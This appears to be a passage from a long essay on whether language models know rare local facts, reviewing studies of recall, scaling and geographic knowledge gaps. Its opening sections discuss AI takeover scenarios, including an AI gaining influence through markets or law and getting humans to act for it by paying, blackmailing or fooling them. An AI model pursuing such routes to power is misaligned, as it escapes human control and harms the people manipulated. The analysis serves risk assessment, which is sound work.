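If analysis was the bottleneck, cheap AI removes it. But AI only makes it cheaper to find facts that have left a trace. If a commissioner's loyalties have left none, a thousand searches will find no more than one did. Errors are another problem. If a tenth of the 15,000 profiles contained a serious mistake, 1,500 commissioners would be misdescribed, and nobody would know which ones without checking. Rivals also benefit from the lower price, so the county could investigate the company for $3.

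### Choosing a better-documented route

An AI that can't understand one county may not need to, because the data centre could probably go in another. Suppose the company knows nothing about local politics and has only a 5% chance of approval in any given county. If it applies in 50 counties and the decisions are independent, its chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Local ignorance looked so damaging in the earlier calculation because the plan needed ten facts to be right at once. It does much less harm to a plan that needs only one success out of many attempts.

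The same reasoning applies to bigger ambitions. Someone who wants influence can look for it in financial markets, software or national law, all of which generate enormous amounts of text. Bostrom's takeover scenarios mostly follow such routes. One of them, which he takes from Yudkowsky, requires a human to receive parcels and follow instructions. Anyone who can be paid, blackmailed or fooled would do, so the AI doesn't have to know a particular person in a particular town beforehand.

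Other people can close a route, which weakens the argument from choice. In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried that an AI able only to trade shares might still gather trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would shut its stock markets, or make buyers sign for shares in person, rather than allow that. Fifty county applications could also attract attention, and after the first ten refusals the other counties might consult each other, so their decisions would not be independent.

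Anyone who wants to control a particular country also has to deal with that country's own army, courts and election officials, and can't substitute another country's. Their names and legal powers are usually public, but how much the generals trust one another is often as poorly documented as the commissioners' loyalties.

### Where the two views part

The disagreement comes down to six questions, most of which evidence can at least partly answer.

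- **Does scale reach the tail?** If larger models learn facts that only a handful of documents mention, much of the gap will close without any special effort. If they improve mainly on well-published subjects, local facts will stay missing.
- **Does the gap follow geography?** A gap concentrated in poorly documented countries would do little to slow an AI in Washington or Beijing. A gap that also runs through every rural county is harder to avoid.
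- **Does search close it?** Acquisition on demand needs an agent that notices what it doesn't know, finds a suitable source and reads it correctly.
- **How much can an AI learn about ordinary people?** The argument from cost depends on whether cheap profiles are accurate, and on whether people who are not famous leave enough traces.
- **What is out of reach online?** Some facts exist only on paper, behind a login or in somebody's memory, and an agent would need access or a cooperative person to get them.
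- **Does anyone need local knowledge in advance?** If people have often gained power in places they barely understood, and learned or hired what they needed along the way, an AI's initial ignorance matters much less.

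## How recall falls with rarity, and what larger models change

In a study first posted in 2022, Kandpal and colleagues concluded that larger models probably wouldn't learn rare facts at any size then foreseeable. Later evidence suggests that this was too pessimistic about moderately rare facts. There is much less evidence about facts that only a handful of documents mention.

### A forecast from 2022

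Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each question in 2.1 terabytes of training text, then compared the counts with the answers of models trained on that text. The largest model, a version of BLOOM with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. On average, accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in documents.

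People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the rarest questions, which suggests that those questions aren't simply harder. A retraining experiment gave more direct evidence that recall depends on the number of relevant documents. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large web collection. They then picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them (about 30% of the collection) and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had only a few, so the deletion made little difference there. The second model also trained for fewer steps, which may explain part of its drop in accuracy, but wouldn't obviously explain why the drop was largest for the best-documented facts.

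On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in parameters. Extrapolating from this trend, the researchers estimated that matching human accuracy would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, nearly six million times as many as the largest BLOOM has. The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ instead, and this thousandfold difference suggests that such extrapolations are a poor guide to the size required.

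Collecting more text didn't look promising either. Kandpal and colleagues found that moderate increases, such as fivefold, usually brought small gains. The five text collections they studied also covered much the same facts well, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, although different teams had compiled them. A county clerk who barely appears in one collection probably won't appear much in another.

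The largest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have since passed 1.6 trillion parameters. That is about nine times the size of BLOOM and far below 10¹⁸, yet the best models now answer many obscure questions correctly. A 2026 formula helps explain how the forecast could have been so far off.

### A formula for size and coverage

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The best-covered topics, such as energy and health, each had more than eight million works in OpenAlex, a public index of research. The least covered, preventing school dropout in rural areas, had 32. A model that can't recall a real paper tends to invent one, and software can catch this by checking the title, authors, year and other details against public indexes. The researchers multiplied a score for authenticity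 by a score for relevance to get a quality score between 0 and 1. One of them co-founded the company behind the checking software, so the others compared its results with human ratings. The software agreed with 94% of the ratings and never passed an invented reference as real.

They fitted this formula to 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

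- **P** is the number of parameters, in billions.
- **S** is the number of scholarly works on the topic, as a stand-in for how much training text covers it.
- **α**, which came out at 1.48, is the weight on size.
- **β**, which came out at 0.46, is the weight on coverage.
- **γ**, at −5.19, sets the starting level.
- **σ** is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and its graph is a stretched S.

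Size alone accounts for 42% of the variation in quality, and size and coverage together account for 60%. Much of the rest probably comes from how developers trained each model. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.32, while the Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.05.

Because the curve is S-shaped, a straight-line forecast from a few model sizes can be badly wrong. On a topic with 100 works, the formula gives a quality of 0.01 for a model with 1 billion parameters, 0.06 at 10 billion, 0.21 at 100 billion, 0.54 at 1 trillion and 0.84 at 10 trillion. The gain between the two smallest models is about 0.04. If every further tenfold increase in parameters added the same amount, reaching a quality of 0.5 would take 10²⁰ parameters, but on the curve it takes about 770 billion. The BLOOM models may have been on the flat lower part of a similar curve. A straight line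 through the steep middle overestimates later gains and soon gives a quality above 1.

At the bottom of the curve, models recall hardly anything and fill in a template. When Smith and colleagues asked the smallest Llama model about political science, eight of its nine references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Further up the curve, models often recalled a real paper but gave the wrong year or co-author. A model that partly recalls a county might make the same kind of error, such as naming a real official but giving them the wrong position.

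### Signal, interference and the price of rarity

Smith and colleagues explain the formula by how a network might store more facts than it has dimensions. Suppose each fact is a direction in a space with N dimensions. Up to N directions can be at right angles to one another, and the network can then read any one of those facts without picking up the others. But the training data contains far more than N facts, so their directions have to overlap, and reading one fact also picks up faint traces of many others. If the directions are close to random, the typical overlap between two of them is about 1/√N, so 100 times as many dimensions would reduce it to a tenth.

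A model recalls a fact when the fact's signal is stronger than the interference. Repeating the fact in more training documents strengthens the signal, and adding parameters reduces the interference, so a very large model can recall a fact from a few mentions when a small model could not. The researchers offer this explanation as motivation for the formula, not as a proof, and other mechanisms might produce the same curve.

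The formula also puts a price on rarity. If one topic has a tenth as many works as another, β log₁₀ S is lower by 0.46. To make up the difference, log₁₀ P has to rise by 0.46/1.48, or about 0.31, so the model has to be larger by a factor of

10^(β/α) = 10^(0.46/1.48) ≈ 2.0

A second fit, which gives credit only for the exact title of a real paper, produces a factor of 1.8. At face value, this strongly supports the expectation that scale will close the gap, because a topic with a thousandth of the coverage would need a model less than nine times as large.

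However, S counts the works on a topic, not the documents that state a particular fact. A small topic can still have a few famous papers, and a model allowed to choose its own ten references will usually choose those. Half of the papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had more than 2,419 citations, and the median citation count for the 405B version was still 806. Across ten models, the median fell by a little more than half with each tenfold increase in size. If that trend continued, a model would have to be about 700 times as large for the median to fall to a tenth.

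That figure probably overstates the difficulty, because a model asked for relevant papers would reasonably list well-known ones first even if it could recall others. The factor for a single fact is probably between 2 and 700.

The formula may also overestimate quality on thinly covered topics. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, it predicts a quality of 0.91 on climate change and 0.56 on school dropout in rural areas. The actual scores were 0.90 and 0.43. This model wasn't among the 16 in the fit and has a different design, so one miss doesn't refute the formula. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the rural topic would take about 50 trillion parameters (their published coefficients give about 33 trillion). Both figures are far below 10¹⁸, but at least 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

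### Room for facts, and getting them in

Interference is a separate problem from running out of space. The earlier estimates of 2 to 4 bits per parameter come from experiments that train models on artificial facts or random data and measure how much the models can reproduce. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word, one estimate is as low as 1.4 bits. A parameter stored in 8 bits can't hold more than 8 bits of information.

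Models reach these capacities under favourable training, which usually means repeating each fact many times. Li cites an estimate that a model with about a trillion parameters could memorise every fact in Wikidata, but only after 100 passes through the data. Developers of large models have usually made about one pass through most of their text, so a clerk who appears on two web pages comes up about twice in training, whatever the model's capacity. Developers could deliberately repeat such pages, but they would have to decide in advance that the pages were worth the computing time.

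### Seven tiers of obscurity

To see what happens to individual facts, Li wrote 1,400 questions, mostly with the help of a language model and public databases. Li then used six reference models of increasing size to sort the questions into seven tiers of obscurity. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third reference model answered it correctly and the second didn't. Tier 7 holds questions that none of the six could answer. Li later removed 89 questions, mostly because a name was ambiguous, and tested 201 models on the rest.

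The table gives an example from each tier and the accuracy of three models. The third column is the average gain from a tenfold increase in parameters, across 93 open-weight models.

| Tier | Example | Gain per tenfold (points) | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The capital of Norway | 7.2 | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| 2 | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 14.4 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
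| 3 | The year of the Battle of Hastings | 27.5 | 51% | 81% | 99% |
| 4 | The year Lawrence Heritage State Park was founded | 29.7 | 26% | 57% | 96% |
| 5 | The year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded | 22.4 | 3% | 22% | 95% |
| 6 | The year the Museu da Misericórdia was founded | 7.7 | 1% | 5% | 67% |
| 7 | The country where Tadekho Hill is located | 2.2 | 1% | 2% | 20% |

Averaged over all seven tiers, accuracy rose by 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, gaining 20 points takes about 18 times as many parameters, and doubling a model's size adds only about 5 points. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted recall better than the number used for each word, so a developer can add room for facts without a proportional increase in the computation needed for each answer.

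Newer models did not know noticeably more than older ones of the same size. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which Li couldn't distinguish from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that rewards reasoning, the corresponding gain was about 2 points a month. The uncertainty allows for a gain in recall of up to about 4 points a year, so better training may have helped a little. Still, the contrast supports Li's argument that better training can fit more reasoning ability into a model of a given size, but not more facts.

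Among the open-weight models, recall of the rarest facts rose by only 2.2 points per tenfold increase in size. The best commercial models reached 22–28% on tier 7, but these scores are hard to interpret. The 360-million-parameter version of SmolLM2 scored 18%, almost as much as GPT-5.5, while the 1.7-billion-parameter version scored 3%. The smaller version surely doesn't contain more knowledge, but a country or a recent founding year is sometimes easy to guess, and Li gave half marks for naming a researcher's field without any supporting detail. The highest-scoring model, a version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, got 28% right and 68% wrong.

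The results on tier 6 are more encouraging. GPT-5 scored 44% and GPT-5.5, a later model, scored 67%. Among open-weight models, the average gain was under 8 points per tenfold increase in size. That average comes mostly from models too small to know any of these facts, so a linear extrapolation from it would have badly underestimated GPT-5.5. Linear extrapolation could also underestimate future models on tier 7.

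### Why some obscure facts get in

The part of Li's test most relevant to the county clerk covers people and places. In 345 of the questions, Li named a computer scientist and asked for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. On average, models recognised 7% of scientists with fewer than 100 citations and 59% with more than 10,000. But citations and similar measures explained only about a third of the differences in recognition between researchers. Models recognised scientists who had their own Wikipedia page or were associated with a very popular software tool at least 86% of the time, regardless of citation count. Each tutorial or manual for such a tool can repeat its author's name.

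After allowing for citations, Li also found a recognition rate of 23% for researchers with common East Asian names, against 45% for those with distinctive names. Some of that difference may come from questions that didn't specify the person clearly, and it may also reflect real confusion between people who share a name.

Some facts about well-known subjects are rarely documented. Questions about when a place was founded were 31 points harder than Li would have predicted from the number of Wikipedia editions with an article on it. A town may appear in thousands of weather reports and sports results that never give its founding date, and few would name its clerk. Models knew most about institutions founded between 1900 and 1950, and less about those founded since 2000, which have had less time to accumulate coverage. Current officeholders have the same disadvantage.

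Letting models reason before answering improved recall only slightly. Across 30 pairs of otherwise identical models, it raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average, and in 12 pairs it brought no improvement. The benefit was largest in tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared in tier 7. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models often store facts they can't produce immediately. Reasoning can help a model recall those facts, but it can't supply a fact the model never stored.

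It is less clear how many rare facts models partly learn. *LUMOS* (2026) reports that models recognised facts about people and things that appeared only once in the training text surprisingly often. On multiple-choice questions where guessing would score 25%, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 54% and one with 32 billion scored 68%. The models couldn't reliably produce these facts on their own, though the gap between what they had stored and what they could state narrowed with size. If these results hold up, a large model can learn something usable from a single mention. But some of the score probably reflects good guessing, since a model can often rule out an implausible option without having learned the fact.

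### How far to trust the tiers

Li chose the questions partly by which models could answer them, which makes the effect of size look more regular than it is. A question got into tier 6 only if Gemini 3.1 Pro, the largest reference model, answered it correctly. Tier 6 is therefore not a fair sample of rare facts, and Gemini's own 94% there doesn't measure how well it recalls them. Tier 7 has the opposite bias because it leaves out everything that Gemini knew. Li also discarded about 15% of candidate questions because a smaller reference model had got them right and a larger one wrong. Many of these were probably badly worded, but the rule also removes real exceptions to the trend. Smith and colleagues chose their topics without regard to what any model knew, so their results are useful support for the trend.

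Refusals are another problem, because Li scores them as wrong answers, which makes a cautious model look ignorant. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51% overall and the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73%, but Sonnet 4 refused to answer 85% of tier-5 questions and its predecessor only 15%. Claude Opus also appears to have known less with each release from 4.6 to 4.8, again most likely because it became more cautious. For an AI that can search, this caution may matter more than the lost points, since a model that guesses confidently has no reason to look further. When Google's smaller Gemma models didn't know an obscure fact, they gave a wrong answer 89–97% of the time, while Claude models did so 3–28% of the time.

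An independent check of the first version of Li's paper, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026), found more basic faults. Li had raised negative scores to zero although the paper said otherwise, and about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Li had used the test to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models, and correcting both faults cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper in about four days and that giving a single figure would not be honest. The revised version, from July 2026, gives a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion.

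Those estimates are too imprecise to show how large a model must be to know a given tier. The finding that recall hasn't improved over time at a fixed size is much better supported. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the calculation adjusting for developer and model family, with and without the scoring error, and got the same result every time.

### What the best scores mean

In Li's July 2026 results, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 83%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 81%. This comparison leaves out Google's newest models because of the bias in tier 6. The averages give each tier equal weight, although the world contains vastly more facts like those in tier 7 than those in tier 1. GPT-5.5 Pro scored at least 94% in each of the first five tiers, 72% in the sixth and 22% in the seventh. If the test drew its facts at random from everything true about the world's towns and their residents,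 the model's average would be far lower.

The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience has risen 40 points since November 2025, to 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. Model size alone probably doesn't explain the rise. Even at the steepest rate in Li's tiers, about 30 points per tenfold increase in size, a 40-point gain would require a model about 22 times as large. Developers may also have trained more heavily on specialist publications, or found better ways for models to use what they had stored. Li found that recall didn't improve over time among models of the same size, but that finding covers only open-weight models, and only up to June 2026, so it doesn't rule out such advances in the latest commercial models. Neither explanation suggests as large a gain in recall of county clerks, since few developers have a strong reason to train on planning commission minutes.

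### Keeping one account and losing the other

A model can also learn a fact without learning that sources disagree about it. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test, ElephantBench, from web pages that a common quality filter would normally exclude from training data. They looked for pairs of pages that gave conflicting accounts of the same thing, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or 27, 1910. They checked that independent sources supported both accounts, then asked 32 models the resulting 1,094 questions without search.

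The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts on 52% of the questions, only one on 45%, and neither, or something false, on just over 2%. Larger models were much more likely to give at least one account. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3.5 models, with 2 billion and 397 billion parameters, the share of questions answered with neither account, or something false, fell from 81% to 9%. But the share answered with only one account rose from 17% to 59%.

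Giving only one account isn't always a fault. One of Mother Teresa's two birthdays is presumably a mistake, and a person who knew the right one might not mention the other. In politics, though, the less common account may be the one that matters. Suppose twenty websites reprint the data centre company's version of how a county vote came about, and one local page gives the residents' version. Pan and colleagues found that answers tended to be more one-sided when more pages supported the majority account, and more complete when more pages supported the minority account. A larger model would probably learn about the vote, but might well learn only the company's version.

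Government and civic affairs was among the weakest subjects. Averaged over all 32 models, many of them small, 12% of answers on it included both accounts, compared with 39% for people, organisations and events. About a third of the answers on government failed completely. Pan and colleagues suggest that details such as vote counts appear less often in training than facts from Wikipedia, which developers often repeat.

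The best models' 2% failure rate shows that they know a lot about moderately rare facts, but it provides little evidence of what they know about an official who appears on one county website. Each account in the test had to be supported by an authoritative source besides the discarded page where the researchers found it, so these facts are better documented than their origin implies. The test also includes Mother Teresa, who is well known.

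### A test that could settle it

A decisive test would start from a complete list, such as every county clerk in office on a given date, so that what models already know doesn't affect which facts are tested. Researchers would need searchable training text, like OLMo's, to count how many documents state each clerk's name and office. They could train models of several sizes on that text and compare recall for clerks with one, three, ten and thirty such documents. Adding invented clerks to known numbers of documents would separate the effect of repetition from other differences between well-documented and obscure counties. Penalizing wrong answers would keep lucky guesses from being counted as knowledge.

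How much larger models would help depends on how many documents a model needs before it is more likely than not to name the right clerk. Models with 360 million parameters needed around 300 exposures to learn most of the invented facts in the experiment described earlier. If that number fell to 30 and then to 3 as models grew, larger models would learn most of the rarely documented facts that have been published. If it levelled off at around 20, they would keep learning about towns and state parks but still couldn't name most of the clerks.

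Each new generation of models could answer a fresh set of questions about people such as county clerks, drawn from public records and not first sorted by what older models knew. Li's method can produce new questions within hours. This would be a cheaper approximation of training several trillion-parameter models for the purpose, which nobody is likely to do. If scores on the rarest questions rose steadily, with wrong guesses penalised, that would be good evidence that larger models were recalling rarer facts. The list of clerks would also show how many have no public document at all, and for them a larger model makes no difference.

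## Which places models know least about

Since recall depends on how many documents state a fact, models should recall less about an official in rural Chad than about a county clerk in Ohio. Most tests that compare countries find such a gap, but its size depends heavily on which questions the researchers ask.

### The same questions about every country

The first large comparison used models from 2023, so its numbers are now mainly history, but its design is still one of the best. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, took 11 statistics that the World Bank publishes for nearly every country, such as population, unemployment and access to electricity, and turned them into 2,225 questions. Every country got the same questions, so nobody could make one region look harder by choosing obscure topics for it. They put the questions to 20 models and measured the error of each answer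 as

error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

where *a* is the model's figure and *b* is the World Bank's. If a country has 10 million people and the model's answer is 8 million, the error is 0.2. A wildly wrong answer has an error close to 1.

The average error was about 0.32 for North America and almost the same for Europe and Central Asia. For sub-Saharan Africa it was near 0.47, about 1.5 times the North American figure. The average error for low-income countries was also about 1.5 times that for high-income countries. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income, and all 20 models showed a gap. But the models of 2023 were bad at these questions everywhere. A typical answer about North America was off by almost a third, though the best models did much better.

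Some of the gap may come from how easy the answers are to guess. Nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model can answer "100%" without having learned anything about that country. In a poor country the figure might be 15% or 70%. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked at each statistic separately, including population, so guessing can't explain all of the gap.

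Other kinds of question give similar results. *TiEBe* (2025) contains more than 23,000 questions about notable events over ten years in 23 regions, and models' scores correlate with a country's GDP, human development and average years of schooling. *TiEBe* probably understates the problem, because it takes its events from Wikipedia's yearly summaries and so leaves out regions with too few documented events. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025), every model was better at checking claims from the Global North, the richer countries, than claims from the Global South.

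### 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia

The largest study of a single thinly documented culture is *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia articles and used a language model to write two questions about each, one in Arabic and one in English. They then tested five other models, all open-weight, with between 8 billion and 120 billion parameters. Each model answered every question eight times. The researchers counted a fact as known if at least 75% of the valid answers were right, weakly known if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise.

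The share of facts that models didn't know ranged from 67% for gpt-oss-120B in English to 93% for Llama 3.1 8B in Arabic. Popularity helped little. Even among the tenth of facts with the most page views, at least 58% were unknown to every model. This doesn't mean that repetition is unimportant, because page views are a poor guide to how often obscure subjects appear in training text, as the OLMo counts showed.

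The grading software compared answers with a list of accepted answers, and Arabic names have many English spellings. In a pilot, the number of facts that counted as known in English rose from 6 to 30 out of 200 once the software accepted alternative names. Without that correction, the study would have reported a large gap caused mostly by spelling. Later checks found a remaining grading error of 5–13%, mainly right answers marked wrong, so the true share of unknown facts is somewhat lower than the published figure.

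Models from different developers overlapped more in the facts they didn't know than in the facts they knew. The phrase "ignorance is shared, knowledge is private" in the study's title refers to this difference. Aijaz and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of facts in both of two sets divided by the number in at least one. The similarity was 0.75–0.91 for the sets of unknown facts and 0.16–0.61 for the sets of known facts.

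However, much of that contrast would appear even if the models' knowledge were unrelated. If two models each knew an independent, random 10% of the facts, their unknown sets would have a similarity of 0.82 and their known sets 0.05. The researchers also report this kind of chance baseline. The real overlap was 5 to 12 times the baseline for known facts, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 times for unknown ones. So models also tend to know the same facts, as one would expect if they learned from similar text.

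In 76–99% of cases where one model didn't know a fact, a model from another developer didn't know it either. A company whose model knows nothing about a town in Jordan would therefore gain little by asking a competitor's model of similar size.

### How much a bigger model would help

Two of the five models belong to Google's Gemma 4 family, so comparing them gives a fairly clean view of the effect of size. Going from 12 billion to 31 billion parameters raised the share of known facts from 6.5% to 12.9% in Arabic and from 10% to 17% in English. Aijaz and colleagues note that at least 80% of the facts were still unknown, and call scaling "an inefficient way to buy the long tail".

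That may be too pessimistic. A gain of 6 or 7 points from 2.6 times as many parameters is about 16 points for each tenfold increase, almost exactly the average rate Li found with a completely different set of questions. If that rate continued, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters would know roughly 40% of the Arabic facts. Two models are a weak basis for such a forecast, and an S-shaped curve like the one in the scaling formula could make the gain larger or smaller. Factors other than size also matter, since the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss left 75.2% of the facts unknown in Arabic, while Qwen3.6, with 35 billion, left 74.8%.

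The study's biggest limitation is that it includes no model with more than 120 billion parameters, while Li's estimate for GPT-5.5 starts at 1.5 trillion. The best commercial models also seem to have absorbed far more of Wikipedia than these five. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts in Calderon and colleagues' test, although that test used a more generous criterion.

Longer reasoning didn't make up for small size. Letting the 12-billion-parameter Gemma reason before answering raised the share of facts it knew in Arabic from 6.5% to 9%. Writing about 20 times as much reasoning text raised gpt-oss's share by 4.6 percentage points. When two of the three models that reasoned didn't know a fact, they wrote about twice as much as when they did, and nearly always gave a wrong answer.

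The study can't show that models know less about the Arab world than about other places, because it has no matching set of facts from anywhere else. Llama 3.1 8B also failed nearly all of Li's tier-5 questions, such as when Eliot, Maine, was founded. A small model would probably fail on most facts picked at random from articles about Ohio.

### When Africa beats Europe

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) did compare regions, with more recent and often larger models. It has 9,045 questions, which people wrote from Wikipedia tables. Each asks for a list of three to ten items, such as the films that won a particular award between 2017 and 2022. The F-score combines the share of a model's items that are correct with the share of the correct items it found, so a model loses points both for inventing items and for leaving them out. Of the 34 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest,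 at 61%.

Models did worst on questions about Africa and Asia and best on questions about the Americas and Europe. Most models scored higher on South America than on any other region outside the United States. This would be surprising if a region's wealth determined how well models answer questions about it, because South America is much poorer than Europe.

The continent scores warrant some caution because some rest on few questions, mostly about one or two countries. The United States accounts for 78% of the questions. South America has 180, of which 120 are about Brazil and 6 about Argentina. Africa has 285, of which 240 are about Egypt and South Africa and only 3 about Nigeria, the continent's most populous country. With 180 questions, luck in which ones the writers picked could move a score by about seven points in either direction. The order of the continents is the same across models,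 but this doesn't reduce the uncertainty because they all answered the same questions. The mix of topics may also differ between continents, which would affect the scores because models scored highest on travel and lowest on lifestyle.

A French quiz produced nearly the opposite order. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) tested 30 open-weight models on 8,640 multiple-choice questions in French from a public quiz site. Another language model labeled each question with a continent where one applied. The averages below combine the published figures for European, Asian and American models. Guessing would score 25%.

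| Continent | Questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 341 | 58% |
| North America | 1,955 | 57% |
| Asia | 690 | 56% |
| South America | 198 | 55% |
| Australia | 66 | 55% |
| Europe | 4,288 | 51% |

Models are unlikely to know more about Africa than about Europe, and Mosolova and Seddah don't claim that they do. The questions about Africa include famous subjects such as Ancient Egypt and the continent's best-known cities, while those about Europe include French cheeses, Belgian beers and comedians most people have forgotten.

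An invented example shows how far the choice of questions can distort a comparison. Suppose models know Africa less well than Europe on famous and obscure subjects alike, but most of the questions about Africa are about famous ones:

| | Europe | Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on famous subjects | 80% | 70% |
| Accuracy on obscure subjects | 30% | 20% |
| Share of questions about famous subjects | 30% | 80% |
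| Overall accuracy | 45% | 60% |

The models score 15 points higher on Africa overall, even though they score 10 points lower on each kind of question about it. The same mix of questions would put Africa 25 points ahead even if the models were equally good on both continents, scoring 80% on famous subjects and 30% on obscure ones.

People who write quizzes probably produce this distortion without noticing. They know the cheeses and comedians of their own country, but for a distant one they ask about whatever is famous enough for them to have heard of it. A quiz written in France or the United States is therefore likely to miss some of what models don't know about Chad. This makes the low scores that Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found for Africa and Asia somewhat more convincing, since they told their writers to pick popular subjects everywhere.

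### Chile and Equatorial Guinea

Vocabulary also lets researchers ask the same questions about many countries. In Spain the usual word for a car is *coche*, while in much of Latin America it is *carro*. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (Kawasaki, 2026) tested ten models using a database in which local linguists had marked the usual words for 934 things in each country. The models were told to answer as if they came from a given country. In one version they answered yes or no about a single word, and in the other they picked all the usual words from a list.

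Eight of the ten models scored highest on Spain in the yes-or-no version, and nine did in the list version. In the list version, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is a perfect match, Spain averaged 0.38. Every model scored lowest on Chile, between 0.125 and 0.152. Always ticking the first few words on the list scored 0.137 across all countries, so the models knew almost nothing about what distinguishes Chilean Spanish.

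Chile has the fourth-largest amount of Spanish web text among the 21 countries, but its vocabulary is among the furthest from Spain's. Equatorial Guinea has the least text, and its vocabulary is the third closest to Spain's. The country came last on average in the yes-or-no version and third in the list version.

A model that answered every question as if it were about Spain would do well on Equatorial Guinea and badly on Chile. Kawasaki suggests something like this as a possible explanation. A good score for a thinly documented place may therefore mean only that the place resembles a well-documented one. Similarly, a model that knows how a typical US county divides up its offices would be right about most counties it has never read about, but confidently wrong about the unusual ones.

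A model's tendency to answer no can also look like ignorance in the yes-or-no version. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no to almost everything, accepting only 1.5% of the words that people really use and scoring zero for 15 countries. It scored above the baseline overall in the list version, so its yes-or-no score clearly understated its knowledge.

### Who has better bread?

A model can also produce skewed judgements about a place, which is a separate problem from missing facts. Kerche and colleagues' audit of ChatGPT is the largest study of such judgements. Between March and May 2025 they sent 20.3 million queries to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Each query forced the model to choose between two places on a question such as which country is safer, has better bread or has smarter people. The audit used 311 such questions, some comparing countries and others comparing states, cities or neighbourhoods.

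One comparison of all 197 countries took 38,612 queries, because the model saw every pair in both orders. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model chose the other country both times. If the choice depended on the order, neither country's score changed. Scores could therefore range from −196 to 196.

France ranked first for bread and for having "artsy" people. Sub-Saharan Africa and the Arabian Peninsula ranked low for bread, despite having their own baking traditions, including flatbreads such as kisra. On the question about smarter people, all the high-income countries were in the top group, most African countries were in the bottom group, and Chad was last.

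These rankings show that the model consistently associates praise with some places and not others. When Kerche and colleagues repeated a query, they got the same answer 97% of the time. But there is no correct answer to who has the best bread, and GPT-4o mini might choose France even if it could describe kisra in detail, so the rankings can't show how many facts the model gets wrong.

Forcing a choice also exaggerates small differences. If the model only slightly favors France in each pair, France still wins nearly all of them and finishes far ahead. Users who simply ask ChatGPT for the best country in the world get a long answer about different criteria. Even when the model was told to pick one, about 16% of the comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal, most often when the question was insulting. The audit covered one small model in English, although on one question the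 larger GPT-4o made a different choice only 3% of the time.

Kerche and colleagues sort the causes into five overlapping biases, two of which help to separate facts from opinions. *Availability bias* comes from how much text about a place is easy to collect, and *pattern bias* comes from which words tend to appear next to the place's name. More text would reduce availability bias but not necessarily pattern bias, because a country can appear in millions of documents that all repeat the same stereotype.

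A model that knows little about a place may still be biased about the people there. According to Kerche and colleagues, *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024) found more favourable judgments of people in richer areas, although the researchers had expected roughly random answers to subjective questions. For an AI that has to act somewhere, such a bias could be worse than a missing fact. An AI that doesn't know the name of Chad's interior minister can notice the gap and look the name up, but if it underestimates the minister because of how people write about Chad online, it has no obvious reason to check.

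### Text, language, income and statistics

Researchers usually attribute the gaps between countries to the amount of text about each place, its language, its income or the quality of its official statistics. The share of training text about each region would be the most direct evidence, but most training text is unpublished, so researchers tend to cite a figure about language instead. According to Kerche and colleagues, 93% of the training text of earlier GPT models was in English. This is weak evidence of how much text covers each region, since a newspaper in Lagos and one in Texas both count as English.

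Income predicts the gaps well in both Moayeri and colleagues' test and *TiEBe*. It affects them indirectly, most likely through schools, newspapers, universities and internet access, all of which produce text. Rich countries with very small populations could help show whether income or the amount of text better explains the gaps. Brunei, which has fewer than 500,000 people, was among the lowest-ranked countries in the audit of GPT-4o mini. This fits the text explanation better, but it is a single case, and it comes from a ranking of opinions.

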